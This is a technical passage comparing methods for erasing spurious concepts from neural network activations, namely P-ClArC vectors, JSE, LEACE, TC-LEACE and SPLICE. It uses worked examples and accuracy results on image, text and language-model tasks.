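A second experiment tested the vectors in P-ClArC on a VGG16 network trained to recognize blond hair. The researchers inserted a timestamp into 40% of the blond images and 0.5% of the others, so the network could use it as evidence for blond hair. They also inserted a white box of varying size at a random position in 50% of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without.

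An ordinary pattern combines all of this. If 15% of the faces are blond, then 93% of the images with a timestamp show blond faces, compared with 10% of those without. The composition formula then gives a timestamp pattern of about s + 0.84d + 0.4b, where b is the shift caused by the box.

The researchers computed patterns for the 40 attributes, the timestamp and the box, then fine-tuned all 42 vectors with γ = 1 and a factor of 100 on the targeted pairs. The paper plots the accuracies without stating them, so we can report only their order:

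- The uncorrected network did much worse on attacked images than on clean ones.
- Projecting out the ordinary pattern raised attacked accuracy slightly and lowered clean accuracy significantly.
- Projecting out the orthogonalized vector gave good accuracy on both.

In heatmaps, the ordinary vector also highlighted the box, while the orthogonalized one highlighted mainly the timestamp.

The penalty pushes a concept's vector toward being orthogonal to those of other concepts, but it doesn't include the classes. It worked here partly because "blond hair" is one of CelebA's 40 attributes, so the penalty also applied between the timestamp's vector and the class direction. In a skin-lesion network with concept labels only for band-aids and rulers, the band-aid's vector could become orthogonal to the ruler's and still point along d. Adding the class labels as extra concepts would fix this.

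Orthogonalizing also moves both vectors in a pair, although only one may be wrong. If we ignore the box and assume that s and d are orthogonal and equally long, the timestamp's pattern has a cosine of 0.64 with d, and the blond pattern is about d + 0.4s because it is contaminated too. Rotating both by the same amount until they are orthogonal reduces the timestamp vector's cosine with d to 0.16, but a pattern estimated within one hair class would have a cosine of 0. The paper compares its vectors only with the ordinary pattern, so we don't know whether they would work better than this simpler method.

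### Joint subspace estimation

*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) uses the class labels directly. Its method, JSE, trains two logistic regressions on the activations at the same time, one to detect the artifact and one to predict the class, and requires their weight vectors to be orthogonal.

The class and the artifact may each need more than one direction, so JSE repeats the fit in two nested loops. The inner loop projects out each class direction it finds and refits until it finds no more. The artifact direction from the last fit is orthogonal to all the class directions found. The outer loop removes this artifact direction and repeats the search for the next one.

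JSE accepts an artifact direction only if two statistical tests show that it predicts the artifact better than a constant guess does and better than it predicts the class. INLP has only the first test, so it can keep removing directions that mainly carry class evidence.

The method assumes that artifact and class features occupy orthogonal subspaces. Holstege and colleagues also give a weaker version of this assumption, in which the true subspaces may overlap but have enough dimensions to contain large orthogonal parts. Under either version, the constraint can reduce accuracy when noise is correlated, because it applies to classifier weights rather than to the feature directions. In the earlier example with a noise correlation of 0.9, the artifact and class directions were orthogonal, but the best weights for detecting them had a cosine of −0.99. Forcing such weights to be orthogonal must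 make at least one classifier worse.

JSE was tested on the last-layer activations of fine-tuned networks, with a new linear classifier trained after each removal. The tasks were telling land birds from water birds, with the background as the artifact (Waterbirds); detecting blond hair, with gender as the artifact (CelebA); and detecting contradiction between two sentences, with "!!" added to the second as the artifact (MultiNLI). In the table, the class and artifact labels agree in 90% of the training examples and are uncorrelated in the test set. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, as percentages.

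| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 86.7 / 72.4 | 78.9 / 55.3 | 74.3 / 49.7 |
| INLP | 82.0 / 71.8 | 73.0 / 57.4 | 55.0 / 48.1 |
| LEACE | 78.5 / 61.1 | 73.5 / 59.6 | 79.8 / 67.6 |
| JSE | 90.4 / 87.8 | 84.9 / 74.4 | 79.9 / 63.4 |

When the training labels were uncorrelated, the average accuracies of these four rows differed by at most half a point on every data set. The differences in the table therefore come from the correlation.

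JSE is clearly best on the two image tasks, but not on MultiNLI, where it removed too little. Its accuracy was 94% and 88% on the two groups that follow the training correlation, but only 74% and 63% on the two that go against it, so the classifier still relied on the exclamation marks. LEACE removed too much, with accuracy of 69% and 68% on the groups that follow the correlation and 92% and 90% on the others. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning makes the two concepts overlap in this language model's activations, which would violate JSE's assumption.

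JSE was also tested on simulated 20-dimensional data that violated its assumption of orthogonality, with an angle of 75° between the artifact and class directions. It returned two orthogonal vectors close to the true ones. It removed a small part of the class direction and left a small part of the artifact, but still beat the other methods. Because the cosine of 75° is only 0.26, this test provides little evidence about strong overlap. JSE also has more difficulty separating the two concepts when they are strongly correlated and the sample is small.

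### LEACE

After JSE, a linear classifier may still be able to detect the artifact. LEACE prevents this on the data used to fit it and, among all linear edits that do so, changes the activations least. *LEACE* proves that preventing detection requires images with and without the artifact to have the same mean activation, so any such edit has to delete the pattern h. The only remaining choice is how to measure the amount to subtract.

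LEACE whitens the activations with their total covariance C, projects out the whitened pattern and then undoes the whitening. For a single yes-or-no label, these three steps combine into

r(a) = a − h fᵀ(a − μ), with f = C⁻¹h / (hᵀC⁻¹h)

where μ is the overall mean. Up to scale, C⁻¹h is the unpenalized least-squares filter. LEACE thus measures the artifact with the filter and subtracts it along the pattern. Using the filter keeps the edit small because the filter cancels correlated noise that would otherwise add to the amount subtracted. If the activations are uncorrelated with equal variance, filter and pattern coincide. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that LEACE then reduces to an ordinary projection.

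The share of the average class gap that LEACE removes is

(wᵀh)(fᵀd) / (wᵀd)

Damage to the gap therefore requires both that the head responds to the pattern and that the class-mean difference overlaps with the filter.

Suppose a layer outputs three numbers and the classes differ by d = (1, 0, 1). The noise has standard deviation 1 in each number, with a correlation of 0.9 between the first two. The artifact points along (0.67, 0.74, 0). The head adds the first and third numbers. The filter is proportional to (0, 1, 0), so it is orthogonal to d. Both edits in the table remove the artifact's entire effect on the margin.

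| Edit | Average class gap lost | Clean accuracy, head fixed | Clean accuracy, head retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 76.0% | 89.5% |
| Pattern projected out | 22% | 77.5% | 89.5% |
| LEACE | 0% | 82.0% | 89.5% |

Clean accuracy rises in both cases because the edits also cancel some noise that the original head did not correct for. The retrained heads are equally accurate because both edits delete the same direction.

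LEACE can also remove more of the gap than a plain projection. In the earlier two-number example, the pattern was (1, 0), the filter was proportional to (1, −0.9) and d was (0, 1). With the best head for that noise, projecting out the pattern leaves the average gap intact, while LEACE removes 81% of it. Accuracy is 69.1% either way, because only the second number carries information afterwards. If other numbers also carried class evidence, the fixed head would give too little weight to the part LEACE shrank.

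Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters compared two ways of removing gender from the last layer of a BERT language model fine-tuned to identify 28 professions from short biographies. With the head fixed, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 78.4% after a method equivalent to projecting out the pattern, but only to 81.1% after LEACE. When they retrained the last layer, the two methods' accuracies were within 0.2 points of each other. The choice of f therefore accounted for most of the loss with the fixed head.

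### Exact erasure with correlated labels

LEACE has no protection against class signal that enters the pattern through correlated labels. As before, let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of class 1 among images with and without the artifact. If s′ and d′ are what remains of s and d after the edit, equal group means require s′ + (p₁ − p₀)d′ = 0, so

s′ = −(p₁ − p₀)d′

As long as some class gap survives and the labels are correlated, the artifact still shifts activations within each class, but now away from the class it used to accompany. This happened with LEACE on Waterbirds. Accuracy on the two common combinations of bird and background fell from 98% and 92% to 61% and 79%, while accuracy on the two rare combinations rose from 77% and 73% to 91% and 95%.

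He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a general version of this result that doesn't assume the same shift in both classes. If the artifact and class labels are correlated, no edit can remove the artifact's linear signal both overall and within each class while keeping any linear class signal. They wanted to protect private information in shared activations, but one of their examples, chest tubes in X-rays, is also a known shortcut for identifying collapsed lungs. In a set of 19,237 chest X-rays, 88% of those with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

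They also derive the cost for an idealized score with normally distributed noise. Suppose that, among patients with the same tube status, the score ranks a sick patient above a healthy one 90% of the time. After an exact erasure, it ranks a sick patient with a tube above a healthy patient without one only

Φ((1 − 0.77) × 1.28) = 62%

of the time. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, 0.77 is p₁ − p₀, and 1.28 is the value at which Φ equals 90%. For the opposite pairing, the figure is 99%, but such pairs are much rarer.

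Their variant, TC-LEACE, deletes the within-class patterns instead of the overall one, which removes at most two directions when there are two classes. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the performance that newly trained linear classifiers lost with LEACE. The tube signal left within each diagnosis was within a preset margin of LEACE's. This is the better target for correcting a shortcut, because we want the tube to stop affecting the score among patients with the same diagnosis, even if the score still correlates with tubes across all patients.

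### SPLICE

SPLICE deletes the same pattern as LEACE and adds a second constraint. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters require the edit to leave the covariance between the activations and the class label unchanged. Let g be the difference between the class means over all images, including those with the artifact. For two yes-or-no labels, the constraints on f are

fᵀh = 1 and fᵀg = 0

Among the vectors that meet both conditions, SPLICE uses the one that changes the activations least. It assumes that this covariance captures the class evidence worth keeping.

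The constraints conflict when h and g are parallel, because we would have to delete a direction and leave it unchanged at the same time. If h = kg for some number k, then fᵀh = k(fᵀg) = 0, but fᵀh must equal 1.

SPLICE's changes to the activations become much larger than LEACE's well before that point. If ρ is the cosine between h and g after whitening with C, SPLICE's average squared change is 1/(1 − ρ²) times LEACE's. This factor is 1.3 at ρ = 0.5, 5.3 at ρ = 0.9 and 50 at ρ = 0.99.

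Correlated labels can make h and g nearly parallel even when the network represents artifact and class in orthogonal directions. Suppose s and d are orthogonal and equally long, both labels are evenly split, and they agree in 90% of images. Then h = s + 0.8d and g = d + 0.8s. If the noise has a standard deviation equal to the length of s, ρ is 0.97 and SPLICE changes the activations 15 times as much as LEACE. SPLICE also turns the clean class difference d into 2.8d + 2.2s, so it amplifies the class signal rather than leaving it unchanged.

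An experiment on raw pixels shows similar amplification. SPLICE removed "smiling" from CelebA images while preserving "glasses", in data where the two labels agreed 90% of the time. It darkened the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lightened it for people without them.

Fitting SPLICE on a sample in which the artifact is equally common in every class avoids this. The pattern h then equals s, and g equals d. For a fixed head, the edit removes the artifact's whole effect and leaves the average class gap unchanged, as long as s and d aren't parallel.

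Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters retrained the last layer with a penalty on large weights. One task was to recognize professors from biographies with information about gender removed, and another was to recognize toxic comments with information about their language removed. SPLICE had higher average and worst-group accuracy than LEACE as the correlation between the labels grew. When profession and gender agreed in 90% of the biographies, LEACE kept 7% of the squared length of the class covariance, and projecting out the pattern kept 0.1%.

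SPLICE's advantage disappeared when the penalty on the classifier's weights was very small, as the paper's equivalence theorem predicts. SPLICE probably had the advantage because LEACE leaves a much smaller class difference, which a classifier can use only with large weights, and the penalty discourages large weights.

The language-model experiments kept the head fixed. The models continued sentences about people in various professions. The aim was to remove gender stereotypes ("plumber" suggests a man) while keeping facts ("waitress" means a woman). The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" increase when a profession's factual score rises by one unit.

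| Model | Original | Plain projection | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

All three methods reduced the corresponding figure for stereotypes from almost 4 to between 0.8 and 0.9. SPLICE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE in every model, and in the two Llama 2 models it increased the effect well above its original size.

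In other tests with a fixed head, the second constraint helped less. On the 28 professions, where the link with gender was weaker, SPLICE and LEACE both scored 81.1%. On sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of 40 professions, SPLICE was the best method for two of the three models when applied to the last layer, but its accuracy in Llama 2 7B fell as it edited more layers. The researchers suggest this may be because SPLICE preserves the covariance with 40 professions at once.

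### When the network uses one direction for both

All four methods can leave artifact signal in place. If adding the artifact moves activations along the class direction d, then the component of v along d is part of the artifact, and projecting out a vector that lacks this component will not remove all of the artifact signal.

The earlier two-class example, in which w is parallel to d, illustrates the drawback. The artifact again moves every image 5 units along s, whose cosine with d is 0.6. We know s exactly, and the reference point is midway between the clean class means. "Halfway" is the vector we get by rotating s and d apart equally until they are orthogonal.

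| Edit | Class gap lost | Artifact effect removed | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 97.7% | 57.9% |
| Project out s | 36% | 100% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Project out the halfway vector | 10% | 50% | 97.1% | 81.2% |
| Project out the vector orthogonal to d | 0% | 0% | 97.7% | 57.9% |
| SPLICE, fitted on balanced labels | 0% | 100% | 94.5% | 94.5% |

Projecting out the vector orthogonal to d leaves every score unchanged, because the head's output doesn't depend on that direction. Accuracy therefore stays the same.

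SPLICE removes the whole artifact effect and none of the class gap, but its clean accuracy is the same as the plain projection's. To keep the gap, it has to subtract a multiple of the second number, which raises the standard deviation of the noise in the margin by 25%. Any edit that deletes s from a two-number layer leaves the same one-dimensional information, whatever the choice of f.

One reply to the objection is that w is rarely parallel to d in a network that needs correcting. A head trained on images with the artifact will often respond to the part of s that lies outside the class direction. If w in the example is (1, 1) instead of (1, 0), the artifact raises the margin by 7 units. Projecting out (0, 1), which is orthogonal to d, removes 4 of them without narrowing the class gap. The other 3 remain because they come from the part of s that lies along d.

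Another reply follows from the weaker reading of JSE's assumption. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, the classes may also differ along directions that the artifact doesn't affect. Deleting s then reduces accuracy only slightly, provided we retrain the head to use those directions.

Neither reply shows how often artifacts and classes really share directions in trained networks. The experiments with the four methods don't settle this either, because they mostly used correlated labels. If s still overlaps with d when estimated from image pairs, applying the projection only to images where a detector finds the artifact, as Bareeva and colleagues do, protects clean images better than any change to v.
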